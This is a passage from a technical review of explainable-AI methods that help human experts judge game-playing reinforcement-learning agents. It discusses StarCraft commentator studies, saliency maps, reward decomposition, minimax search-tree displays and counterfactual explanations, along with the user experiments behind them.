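| Losses, income and other measures of success | 18 (16%) | 12 (19%) |
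| Upgrades and buildings | 7 (6%) | 7 (11%) |
| Production list | Always on | 11 (18%) |
| No list | Not recorded | 4 (6%) |
| Total | 112 | 62 |

These shares come from the raw counts. The 2021 article gives 14% for the commentators' use of the units list, but 51 out of 112 is 46%.

Commentators visited the units list 51 times, 30 of them because combat was approaching. Ten of their 13 checks on past results came shortly after a fight, and 29 of their 36 switches to a player's own view were to judge scouting. They paid more attention to what players were doing and could see than to measures of success. Dodge and colleagues contrast this with explanation systems that prioritize those measures.

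Three of the ten commentary teams made 43 of the 51 visits to the units list, so checking the armies before a fight may be their habit rather than the whole profession's. Using a player's own view is a better-supported part of the routine, since all ten teams did it at least once.

Even professional commentators missed events. One team was watching a fight at one base while a second fight destroyed a base elsewhere, and they worked out only afterwards what had happened. StarCraft lists the units and buildings in production but not fights or scouting trips, so the commentators had to find those by moving the camera around the map.

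### Choosing what to show

The strongest argument for a permanent panel of actions in progress is that professionals chose to work with one. The panel also saves reviewers from clicking through buildings to learn what is under construction. But it takes up space, and Pair 10 hid it whenever they weren't looking for something specific. People can also miss what it shows. New bases appear in the production list while they are being built, yet of the three pairs who kept the list open, two noted seven of the eight new bases and the third noted three. Nobody has compared reviewers who had the panel with reviewers who didn't, so the case for it comes from watching what people do.

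Showing reviewers what the agent could see has similar support. StarCraft lets reviewers switch to this view, which saves space but helps only if they think to use it. If they forget to switch back, they lose sight of the rest of the game. Shading the hidden ground on the main map might avoid both problems, though this is untested. But the view shows only what information the agent had. An army may have been visible without affecting the agent's decision, and reviewers would need an explanation of the decision to find that out.

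Alerts could help reviewers notice events that are important but dull to watch. StarCraft already shows commentators an alert when workers die. Expansions would be just as easy to flag, and Dodge and colleagues point out that they are known to be important before anyone analyses the game. In a replay, an alert could be a mark on the timeline for the reviewer to open later. However, designers may choose events based on their knowledge of human play and leave out the strange habits that make a learned agent risky. Too many alerts would also distract reviewers.

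Researchers have not tested alerts on people reviewing a strategy-game agent. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. Sixty-six people supervised two self-driving vehicles on a simulated search mission, reviewed four moments from it and then ran a second mission. One group saw a replay with coloured highlights on the hazards and vehicles. The vehicle highlights showed whether each vehicle was driving itself, slowing down, stopped or under human control. A second group saw a plain recording, and a third had only a spoken description.

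The three groups did not differ significantly in how much their team performance improved. Situation awareness improved more with the highlighted replay, especially among people who started with little. This supports using highlights to make a moment easier to understand, but the experimenters had already picked all four moments, so the study doesn't show that highlights help people find the right one.

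In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) describe an agent that cooks alongside a person in the game Overcooked-AI. In a pilot with eight students, the agent announced its current task at every step of the game, which the students found overwhelming. The researchers then limited messages to when the person was in the agent's way, the agent was about to do something essential, it had travelled a long way since its last message, or it had changed tasks. They also required at least six seconds between messages. A review tool could limit its messages in a similar way, though its triggers would have to suit someone judging the agent rather than cooking with it.

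A to-do list would help reviewers return to what they were examining before an interruption. Players often dropped a line of inquiry when a battle started and then forgot it. Penney and colleagues suggest the list because to-do lists had made people more effective at debugging spreadsheets, where they also had to choose among several promising directions. The idea has not been tested in StarCraft. Writing notes takes time, and the players already had a form to fill in, so saving an item should take one click and record both the time and the camera position. The list would not help reviewers find events they had missed.

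The most ambitious proposal, from Dodge and colleagues, is a recommender, a program that suggests where to look next by weighing the effort of considering many paths against the risk of neglecting one for too long. This would address the many-paths problem directly, but nobody has built or tested one for this purpose. It would have to keep up with a fast game, and it would strongly influence the verdict, since reviewers would seldom see what it left out. If it learned from what people usually look at, it would send them to even more fights. Penney and colleagues cite research in which people were more confident when a computer helped them combine uncertain data, but still preferred to compare the data themselves when the stakes were high. A recommender should therefore show why it suggests a moment and let the reviewer browse freely. A later section covers the further problems of choosing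 moments automatically after the game.

### Explanations during play and on replay

Unlike a reviewer with a recording, someone playing alongside an agent usually has to read explanations while acting. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (NeurIPS 2021), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues studied both watching and playing in the building game Minecraft. They tried two kinds of explanation: a short status line about what the agent had decided to do, and a decision tree, which is a diagram of the agent's rules, with the current branch highlighted.

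In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation and ten minutes with none. The researchers interrupted them every two minutes with questions. Both explanations helped people understand how the agent made decisions, and the tree also helped them predict what it would do. Neither helped them describe the current state of the game, which they could already see. Reviewers need to predict what an agent will do, so the tree's result favors detailed explanations when people only have to watch.

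In the second experiment, 30 people built a house with the agent, which gathered materials and made some of the parts. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" by how fast they had built the same house alone. In this report's terms, all 30 were domain experts.

| | Status line | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Slower builders ("novices") | Finished sooner than with no explanation | No benefit; slower than with the status line |
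| Faster builders ("experts") | Slower with explanations than without (both kinds combined) | Slower with explanations than without (both kinds combined) |

The faster builders were even slower when the display also showed what the agent believed they were doing. Paleja and colleagues think the agent already behaved much as experienced players expected, so reading about it wasn't worth the time. That is plausible, but they had written the agent's rules by hand to make it cooperative. A learned agent that behaved in unexpected ways might give good players more reason to read. The groups were also small, and the researchers defined them only after seeing two clusters in the building times.

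Participants as a whole rated the same agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with the decision tree than when it came with no explanation, even though the tree had not helped either group build faster. A designer who chose a display by asking players which one they liked would have picked the wrong one for this task.

Fernandes and Sardinha later repeated the comparison with a learned agent. Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, played four 80-second rounds of Overcooked-AI with written explanations, the same explanations spoken aloud, or none. People with explanations scored 114 on average and those without scored 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points a round compared with 4.6, but this difference was not statistically significant either. These averages imply that they began about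 18 points behind and ended about four behind, so they may just have been catching up. The experiment was so small that it could detect only large effects.

Its clearest finding was that people who heard the agent's messages felt the weakest bond with it, rating it 3.2 out of 7, against 4.3 for those who read the messages and 4.7 for those who had none. The agent chose its task again at every step, so it often announced one thing and did another. Speech made this hard to miss, while several people in the text group didn't notice the messages at the bottom of the screen until late in the experiment. One participant who had no explanations wrote of the same unreliable agent, "I think we became friends". Fernandes and Sardinha treat the weaker bond as a drawback, and for teamwork it may be, but it is useful for a reviewer to learn that the agent doesn't stick to its announced plans.

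Live explanations may work better when they show more of what the agent is about to do. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) reports that people coordinated better with two types of learned agent in Overcooked when a separate program predicted and displayed the agent's next several actions. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), however, people who got to know an agent during play reported more effort and frustration than the other groups, and their awareness of the situation was similar.

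None of these experiments gave people the same explanation both live and on replay and then asked when they would rely on the agent. Until someone does, it makes sense to put detailed explanations in the replay. A person supervising the agent in a live game needs only a short status line close to the action, which experienced players can turn off.

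## Explaining one decision by attention maps and expected rewards

A reviewer who pauses the replay at a decision usually wants to know why the agent made it. A saliency map colours the parts of the game that most affected the agent's choice. Reward decomposition lists the kinds of gain and loss the agent expected from each action. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested both, separately and together, on people with no training in AI.

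### Making a saliency map

Many agents estimate a Q-value for every available action and pick the highest. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then plays on as usual. To find out what that number depends on, a program can change the state piece by piece:

1. Record Q(s, a) for the action under review.
2. Change one property of one object u, such as a fort's health, and leave everything else alone. This gives a slightly different state, s′ᵤ.
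3. Feed s′ᵤ to the agent and read off its new value for the same action.
4. Calculate the size of the change: Δᵤ = |Q(s′ᵤ, a) − Q(s, a)|.
5. Colour the object according to Δᵤ, restore it, and go on to the next one.

Suppose the agent values an attack on a fort at 30. When the fort has 30% less health, the value falls to 21, so Δ is 9. Changing a distant town from friendly to enemy raises the value only to 31, so Δ is 1. The fort therefore appears bright on the attention map, while the town stays dark.

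Anderson and colleagues drew five such maps for each value. They removed tanks; swapped friends with enemies, large objects with small ones, and cities with forts; and raised and lowered health by 30%. Other methods blur small patches of the screen, or use the network's internals to calculate which pixels its output is most sensitive to. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) introduced maps that mask whole objects, which suit players better because players think in terms of objects such as forts and tanks.

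The formula ignores the direction of the change. If lower health had raised the value to 39, the fort would have had the same colour, so the map shows that health mattered but not whether the agent prefers weak or strong targets. The program also changes one thing at a time. If two friendly towns each give the agent enough reason to stay away, removing either one may change little, and both may stay dark.

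### Splitting the expected reward

The 30 in that example is a single total. Reward decomposition breaks it into parts that the developers have named before training. The agent receives a separate reward for each kind, c, and learns a separate value, Q_c, for each. The value of an action is the sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here are two invented targets:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage done | 60 | 40 |
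| Damage taken | −20 | −5 |
| Harm to friends | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

The agent prefers B by five points, and the parts of the totals show why. By choosing B, it expects to deal 20 fewer points of damage but to avoid 15 points of damage to itself and 10 points of harm to friends. An expert who sees no friendly units near A can challenge the −10, without which A would be worth 40 and the agent would have attacked it. Another expert may accept every forecast but object that the rewards the developers chose make the agent too cautious.

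These parts are faithful, meaning they match what produced the decision, because the agent adds up exactly these numbers and picks the action with the largest total. They can still be wrong about the game. A bar of −10 could mean a small loss that is certain or a large one that is unlikely, and it doesn't show when the loss would come. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses timing by further splitting each kind of reward according to when the agent expects to collect it.

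Many agents learn from a single combined reward. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of an existing reward function and rewrites it as named components. This could make the method much easier to add to a finished agent. But designers who estimate the components afterwards should check that they add up to the value the agent used, and that each name fits its component.

### The 4-Towers experiment

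Anderson and colleagues built a small game, 4-Towers, in which the agent's tank sits in the middle of four quadrants and must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying a target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

None of the 124 participants was a computer science student or had taken an AI course, and 97 had played RTS games for at least ten hours. In a two-hour session, they reviewed 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before seeing what the agent did. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got reward bars and one got both, with 30 to 32 people in each.

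At the end, everyone described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer insights and took some off for mistakes.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw only one of the two did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, the 62 people who had seen reward bars scored higher than the 62 who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

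The most likely reason is that people learned different things from the two explanations, so someone who saw both could earn points for both. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps.

However, this doesn't show that adding saliency maps to reward bars helps. Anderson and colleagues report no significant difference between the group that had both and the group that had only the bars. The group with both also saw up to four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group saw one. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score, which people could almost read directly from a set of bars with totals.

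The bars' clearest success was a hidden fault. The agent almost never attacked its friends, yet it expected heavy penalties for harming them even when it attacked enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and traced it to the rule by which the agent learned:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

After each action, the agent moved its estimate of that action's value a little (α = 0.1) towards the reward it had just received plus the discounted value (γ = 0.9) of its next action, a′. During training it sometimes chose a′ at random, and a random attack can hit a friend. The agent therefore learned to expect such accidents and kept those estimates after the random moves stopped. A replay alone would hardly have revealed this problem. Only eight participants spotted it, all of them among the 62 who had seen reward bars.

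Among people who saw no explanation, those who had played RTS games tended to describe the agent better (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was −0.02 among people who saw only the bars and −0.19 among those who saw both explanations. These correlations are imprecise because each group had about 30 people, but they suggest that the bars may help weaker players more than experts.

### Predicting the next move

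Participants who described the agent well did not reliably predict its decisions. Results depended heavily on the situation, and no group improved over the 14 decisions.

| Situation | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy choices | 2, 3, 5, 13 | At least 75% of people with no explanation were right |
| Choices where simple reasoning worked | 6, 9, 11 | People with no explanation did best; people with both did worst |
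| The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | 10, 12 | No group beat random guessing (25%) |
| The agent ignored an enemy tank and attacked something else | 4, 7 | No group beat random guessing, but people with reward bars did better |

At decision 4, many people expected the agent to save a friendly city from a tank. Only 19 people predicted the target it chose, and about 13 of them had seen reward bars. None of the agent's six named rewards was for damaging a tank, which may be why the bars helped. But 13 out of 62 is still worse than guessing. At decision 10, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly, perhaps because they overlooked how much the agent's own health mattered.

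Dodge and colleagues later wrote that the bars were more helpful for prediction than saliency maps, but the original article leaves open whether the bars helped at all. The two groups with bars had the highest accuracy on five decisions, and the group with only saliency maps also had the highest accuracy on five.

People who saw the bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). At every decision, people with both explanations took longer than the extra time for each explanation alone would predict, although they may have spent some of that time on their extra saliency maps. In a shorter first report of the experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) counted 17 occasions when someone in the group with both explanations ran out of time, compared with ten in the other three groups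 combined.

The full display had 24 reward bars for only four possible actions, each with five saliency maps. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compared the 4-Towers data with predictions in a game that had 144 actions, which would need 864 bars at six per action. Anderson and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand. In a larger game, the interface would also have to limit the comparison to a few actions.

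### Stories that saliency maps cannot support

In the tutorial, Anderson and colleagues described saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to understand but misleading, because a bright tank on a saliency map means only that changing the tank changed a number the agent computed, while someone who sees a human player staring at a tank can reasonably guess that the player is worried about it.

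Researchers also use saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour, often without testing the explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

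Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations on Atari games by changing the game itself:

- In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the map lit up around a gap in the wall. This seemed to show that the agent aims at gaps. When the researchers moved the whole wall sideways, the bright area did not reliably move with the gap.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Tampering with the score made the agent play worse, by amounts that depended on how the researchers changed it, while the maps stayed almost the same.
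- Enemies in Amidar seemed to get brighter as they came closer. Measurements over 1,000 frames found only weak relations, which pointed in different directions for different enemies. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

They concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring but not for explaining. In Amidar, for example, the map drew attention to the score, an odd feature that did affect play, but it could not show how the agent used the score.

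The 4-Towers maps avoid part of this criticism because turning a friendly fort into an enemy one usually produces a plausible position, whereas blurring pixels can produce a picture that no game would show. Readers of the maps can still invent a motive for what they see.

### Saliency in chess

Attention maps depend heavily on the method used to compute them. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a chess position in which the engine Stockfish traps a rook and queen with a bishop. Older maps highlighted White's own queen, which has no part in the trap. Removing a queen makes almost every move worse, so its Δ is large even though the queen does not explain this move.

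Their method, SARFA, looks at how the chosen move compares with the alternatives. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to one:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here â is the chosen move. Removing a piece lowers its share by Δp. The method also measures how much the removal reshuffles the agent's preferences among the other moves, D, and turns this into K = 1 / (1 + D). The saliency of the piece is

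S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is high only when removing the piece hurts the chosen move in particular and leaves the ranking of the others mostly alone.

Forty club-level players tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Older method that blurs parts of the input | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
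| Older method that masks objects | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

(The article's text calls the last method marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own figures.)

With the older maps, players did much worse than with no map at all. SARFA's map highlighted the pieces involved in the right answer, so it worked as a hint. The experiment did not test whether a map helps anyone notice that an engine has chosen badly, which makes SARFA's success less relevant to a reviewer. SARFA also can't mark an empty square, because there is no piece on it to remove, although an open file is often the reason for a chess move. It removes one piece at a time, so it can miss combinations. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) instead uses Shapley values, which average what each piece contributes across many combinations of the others.

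### What newer tests found

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence against relying on saliency maps. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to each pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people then saw explanations of single decisions and chose the goal they thought the agent was pursuing.

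| Explanation | Correct answers (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Expected reward over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

For every goal, the most common answer among people with a saliency map was wrong. They had misread the maps in a consistent way. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only about 24% of those were correct.

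The puzzle solvers already knew the engine's goal and needed to find the relevant pieces, whereas the Ms. Pac-Man viewers had to work out the agent's goal, which a map of important objects does not show. The study recruited these viewers online without selecting them for knowledge of the game, but neither familiarity with Ms. Pac-Man nor other background details predicted their accuracy well.

The reward forecast did little better than chance for three of the goals. It reached about 50% for the agent trying to lose a life, because that was the only agent with negative rewards. People also rated the forecast the hardest explanation to understand. These results are evidence against showing people unlabelled reward numbers, but they are weak evidence about reward decomposition, which depends on naming the parts. In this test, a label such as "dots eaten" would have given away the answer.

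Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from saliency by adding up each object's saliency over 50 game states instead of reading single maps. They compared ten agents from each of four learning methods. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total saliency in agents from two of the methods and about 20% in the others. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the performance of the 60% group collapsed, while the 20% group played as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score affected neither group.

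One of the fragile methods had scored about as well as the robust ones in normal play, so its score did not reveal the weakness. Finding the weakness took many agents, labelled objects and a follow-up experiment, so this is a job for developers, who can pass the result on to the reviewer.

### Matching the explanation to the question

| The expert's question | What to show | What it can't settle |
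|---|---|---|
| "Why did it attack the fort and not the tank?" | Reward bars for both actions, side by side | Whether the estimates are right |
| "Is it being too careful with its own units?" | The bars for damage taken and harm to friends, over several decisions | Whether it expects a likely small loss or an unlikely large one |
| "Did that tank make any difference?" | A saliency map, followed by a rerun with the tank changed | Why the tank mattered |
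| "What does it expect the enemy to do?" | Neither | |

Anderson and colleagues measured how well people understood the agent, which is not the same as whether they knew when to trust it. The Oregon State group next turned to search trees, partly so that reviewers could inspect predicted futures.

Reviewers who misuse a saliency map usually show it in how they talk about the agent. For example, "It's worried about the tank" attributes a motive to the agent, which a saliency map cannot show. With reward bars, the warning sign is that the reviewer stops looking at the game. In 4-Towers, people who had only the bars mentioned the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 of their 14 predictions, compared with 11.6 for people with no explanation. A reviewer may also treat a bar as a fact about the game rather than an estimate, and so accept a value that they could see was wrong by looking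 at the game map.

Atrey and colleagues suggest writing every claim from a saliency map in three parts: what is bright, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what it does as a result. For example, a reviewer might write that enemy tanks are bright, so the agent has learned to recognise threats to its cities and therefore attacks nearby tanks. A developer can test this claim by moving the tank away from the city and running the decision again. If the agent chooses the same target wherever the tank stands, the reviewer should drop the explanation, even if it fits the map.

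## Explaining one decision by the futures the agent predicts

A search tree contains the possible actions, replies and resulting states that an agent examined before choosing, so it can show what the agent expects its opponent to do. Dodge and colleagues tried one partly because they suspected that people find it hard to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model of its own.

### How the Tug-of-War agent searches

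In Tug-of-War, each player receives 100 minerals a round, plus 75 for every pylon. A building that produces marines costs 50 minerals, one for banelings costs 75 and one for immortals costs 200. Each building then produces one unit every round. Players can build in only one lane per round, but a player with enough money may still have tens of thousands of possible purchases. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe how the agent deals with them:

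1. It ranks its own possible purchases and keeps the best 20.
2. It ranks the enemy's purchases from the enemy's side and keeps the best ten.
3. For each of the 200 combinations, it predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later.
4. From each predicted state it repeats the process with five purchases of its own and three of the enemy's. This gives 3,000 states, one minute ahead.
5. It estimates its chance of winning from each of those 3,000 states.
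6. It passes these values back to the present by minimax, a rule that assumes the enemy will always choose the reply that is worst for the agent.

In symbols, the value of a state s is

V(s) = max_a min_b V(T(s, a, b))

Here a is the agent's purchase, b is the enemy's, and T(s, a, b) is the state the agent predicts will follow.

A much smaller, invented tree shows the arithmetic. The agent can buy banelings or a pylon, and the enemy can buy marines or save its money. In the next round, the agent can buy marines or banelings, and the enemy again has two replies. Each pair of numbers gives the agent's estimated chances of winning, in per cent, against those two replies.

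| Agent's first purchase | Enemy's reply | If the agent next buys marines | If the agent next buys banelings | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banelings | Buys marines | 80, 70 | 90, 60 | 70 |
| Banelings | Saves | 55, 65 | 40, 75 | 55 |
| Pylon | Buys marines | 45, 50 | 35, 60 | 45 |
| Pylon | Saves | 85, 88 | 70, 95 | 85 |

In the first row, if the agent bought marines, the enemy would hold it to 70, and if it bought banelings, to 60. The agent would therefore buy marines, so the state is worth 70. By the same reasoning, banelings as the first purchase are worth 55, the lower of 70 and 55, and the pylon is worth 45, so the agent buys banelings.

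The pylon has the higher average (65 against 62.5), so a reviewer who expects the enemy to save may think the agent is too timid. Minimax does make the agent cautious, because it assumes the enemy sees the agent's purchase before choosing, while in the real game both players choose at the same time.

### What the display shows and what it hides

The display that Khanna and colleagues used starts with the current state on the left and shows five of the agent's 20 purchases: the best two, the middle one and the worst two. Beside each purchase are the enemy's strongest reply, the predicted next state, another pair of purchases and the state after that. Each state is drawn as a small map, with four areas per lane and shapes that show how many troops of each type are in each area. The agent works from the same coarse description, so reviewers can read its predictions directly. This would be much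 harder with an agent that searches through states represented only by numbers inside a neural network.

The display also splits the chance of winning by how the game could end, which is a form of reward decomposition. Any of the four bases could decide the game, either by being destroyed or by having the lowest health at the end. This gives eight possible endings, and their probabilities add up to 100%. The agent's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of the four endings in which an enemy base decides the game. If the agent predicts that it will win by destroying the enemy's top base, for example, a reviewer can check whether the top lane is really going well.

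Showing only the strongest reply hides useful information. In the small tree above, the reviewer would see 55 for banelings and 45 for the pylon, but not the 85 that the pylon would be worth if the enemy saved. The agent also prunes the purchase it ranked 21st without working out what would follow, so no display can show that future. If the agent wrongly pruned the enemy's option of buying marines, it would value the pylon at 85 and buy it.

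In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested an early paper version of the display on 11 students. It showed the agent's four best purchases, but one student wanted "All the possible actions and all possible outcomes." Another wanted to see both the best and worst choices, which the later display shows. In a second study, several people asked why the agent had not spent all its money. Players think of "spending everything" as one kind of move, but the agent has no such category, so answering the question could mean comparing many separate purchases. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting reviewers search for all purchases of a chosen kind.

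An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the agent's reasoning, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The full tree is both, but it has 3,000 end states, too many for a person to read, and shortening it means trading soundness against completeness. Five branches copied exactly from the tree are sound but incomplete. A summary such as "it is playing for the top lane" covers more of the tree but may be false of some branches. Khanna and colleagues warn that users may see an incomplete explanation as concealment, while a very complete one can make a fault hard to find. Soundness matters more for finding faults, because a reviewer who spots an impossible prediction needs to know that it came from the agent and not from a careless summary.

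People can also read too much into an accurate display. One student in the paper study said, "I feel certain that the friendly's trying to destroy the bottom nexus" (a nexus is a base). The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the tree could not have shown a long-term plan. The display should show how far ahead the agent looks.

### Finding faults with knowledge of the game

A reviewer who knows the rules can check a prediction without knowing anything about neural networks. In one example from Khanna and colleagues, an error in the agent's model of how the game unfolds led the tree to show the enemy with two immortals in the next state. The enemy had just bought its first building for immortals, and each building makes one per round, so it could have at most one.

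In the other example, two branches differed by a single marine building. The agent estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in one and 0.1% in the other. An experienced player knows that one extra marine building should not turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss, even though no rule forbids it. The predicted states were plausible, so the fault was probably in the value function, which scores them.

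Khanna and colleagues based both examples on real faults in the trained agent, but exaggerated them so that participants in a controlled fault-finding experiment could notice them. Lam and colleagues describe a similar fault in its original form. Two nearly identical branches both led to a likely win, but the agent expected to destroy the enemy's top base in one and the bottom base in the other. A reviewer who looked only at the total chance of winning could easily miss the difference.

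Lam and colleagues found it in a case study with five people: three of the system's main developers and two designers of the agent. They spent about four hours with the trees from 13 games the agent had lost. They found several faults:

| What a player knows | What the agent predicted |
|---|---|
| A base cannot regain health | A badly damaged base had more health a round later |
| Immortals come from a particular building | The enemy had two immortals and no such building |
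| Purchases in one lane do not affect the other | The number of marines in the bottom lane changed with purchases in the top lane |
| The game ends when a base falls | The agent still had a chance of winning after losing a base |

Faults like these can change a decision even when the chosen action looks reasonable. Suppose the agent in the small tree wrongly predicts an extra enemy immortal in the second row and lowers all four scores there by 15 points. The value of that state falls from 55 to 40, so banelings are worth only 40 and the agent buys the pylon. The reviewer would see an ordinary purchase and might never suspect the error.

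Once the team had described the fault in general terms, they wrote a script to search six of the lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. It found this error just before the end of four of the games, and some of the predicted increases were larger than 10%. This is a good way to learn how common a fault is, but it does not show that the fault caused the losses. The team did not run the script on games the agent won, and they did not report correcting the prediction to see whether the agent would have acted differently.

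The case study shows that the people who built the agent can use trees to find its faults. They knew how its parts worked and where it had probably had little training. A domain expert could make most of the checks in the table but would need more help deciding where to look.

### Trees compared with win probabilities alone

Dodge and colleagues compared two displays with 22 students who had experience of RTS games and no training in AI. Eleven saw the tree. The other 11 saw only the current state, the agent's possible purchases and their estimated values, which is what a model-free agent could offer. Both groups judged the same decisions, because the researchers used the same model-based agent for both and cut off the tree for the second group.

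Everyone reviewed seven decisions from a game that the agent won. They predicted each move, watched it, studied the explanation for two minutes and answered questions. The researchers then counted statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation:

| Kind of statement | Values only | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation taken directly from the display | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about how the agent works | 9 | 16 |
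| Report of a fault, or of something confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 without it. The two groups also reported different kinds of faults. In all four reports from the group without the tree, people questioned the agent's strategy, and in three they asked why it had bought nothing in round 36. The agent won in round 37, so keeping the money did it no harm. People with the tree could compare the agent's predictions with what happened. One noticed that the agent "keeps assuming an attack on the bottom", and another pointed out that the enemy had sent marines and banelings when the agent expected only marines.

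The totals exaggerate the tree's advantage. The largest difference is in observations, and a display that contains predictions gives people more to observe. The 68 statements also came from only 50 written answers, apparently because one answer could count under several headings. With 11 people in each group, the researchers did not test the difference statistically, nor did they measure whether people understood the agent correctly or whether the tree helped them decide when to use it. The study's best evidence is the content of the fault reports, because without the tree nobody could have caught a false prediction about the enemy.

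The tree also had drawbacks. Among the 15 people who completed a workload questionnaire, those with the tree reported less mental demand (a median of 11 against 14.5) but more frustration (9 against 3). One asked, "Where does the % come from?" The tree doesn't show this, so reviewers can follow the reasoning only as far as the values at the ends of its branches.

Of the 21 participants whose screen recordings survived, ten did no more than move around the diagram and zoom. They could have opened more branches but saw only those that were open at the start, so the choice of which branches to open by default matters a great deal.

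### Engine lines in chess and Go

Chess and Go players already use explanations of this kind. A chess engine usually shows the sequence of moves it expects from both sides, with a score, and Go programs often show a chance of winning for each candidate move. Players can also enter their own move and see how the program would respond, which lets them check some of what the display leaves out.

However, the best method for finding faults in Tug-of-War, looking for impossible positions in the search tree, does not work on programs such as AlphaZero. As Dodge and colleagues note, these programs search with the exact rules of the game, so their trees contain no such positions. A reviewer can only question how the engine evaluates a position or which moves it neglects, and both are hard to judge when the engine is the stronger player.

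The Tug-of-War studies therefore provide little evidence about what players learn from engine lines. KataGo's users apparently overlooked the weakness, which is a reason for caution, but they were mostly trying to improve their own play, and someone looking for faults might have noticed it.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. This is useful to someone deciding when to use an agent, because it gives them a circumstance to watch for. Counterfactuals also work for model-free agents. Researchers usually produce them by building a second model that imitates or summarises the agent's behaviour, so reviewers depend on that model being right.

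*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) explains an agent that played a simplified StarCraft II with four actions. Madumal, Miller and colleagues drew a graph by hand to show which quantities affect which others. In the graph, supply depots and barracks lead to a larger army, which destroys enemy units and buildings. A program then learned the size of each effect from the agent's games. When asked why the agent had not built barracks, the system compared the actual situation, with one supply depot, to a situation with three, in which barracks would have been the right choice. It answered that the agent was trying to get more supply depots in order to destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

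The researchers showed recorded games to 120 people recruited online, who then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
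| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal graph did significantly better than the last two, but the more detailed one did not. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may have needed more interaction with the agent, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, participants were right not to trust it more. Most participants had little experience of StarCraft (they rated their experience about 2 out of 5 on average), so the result may not apply to experts.

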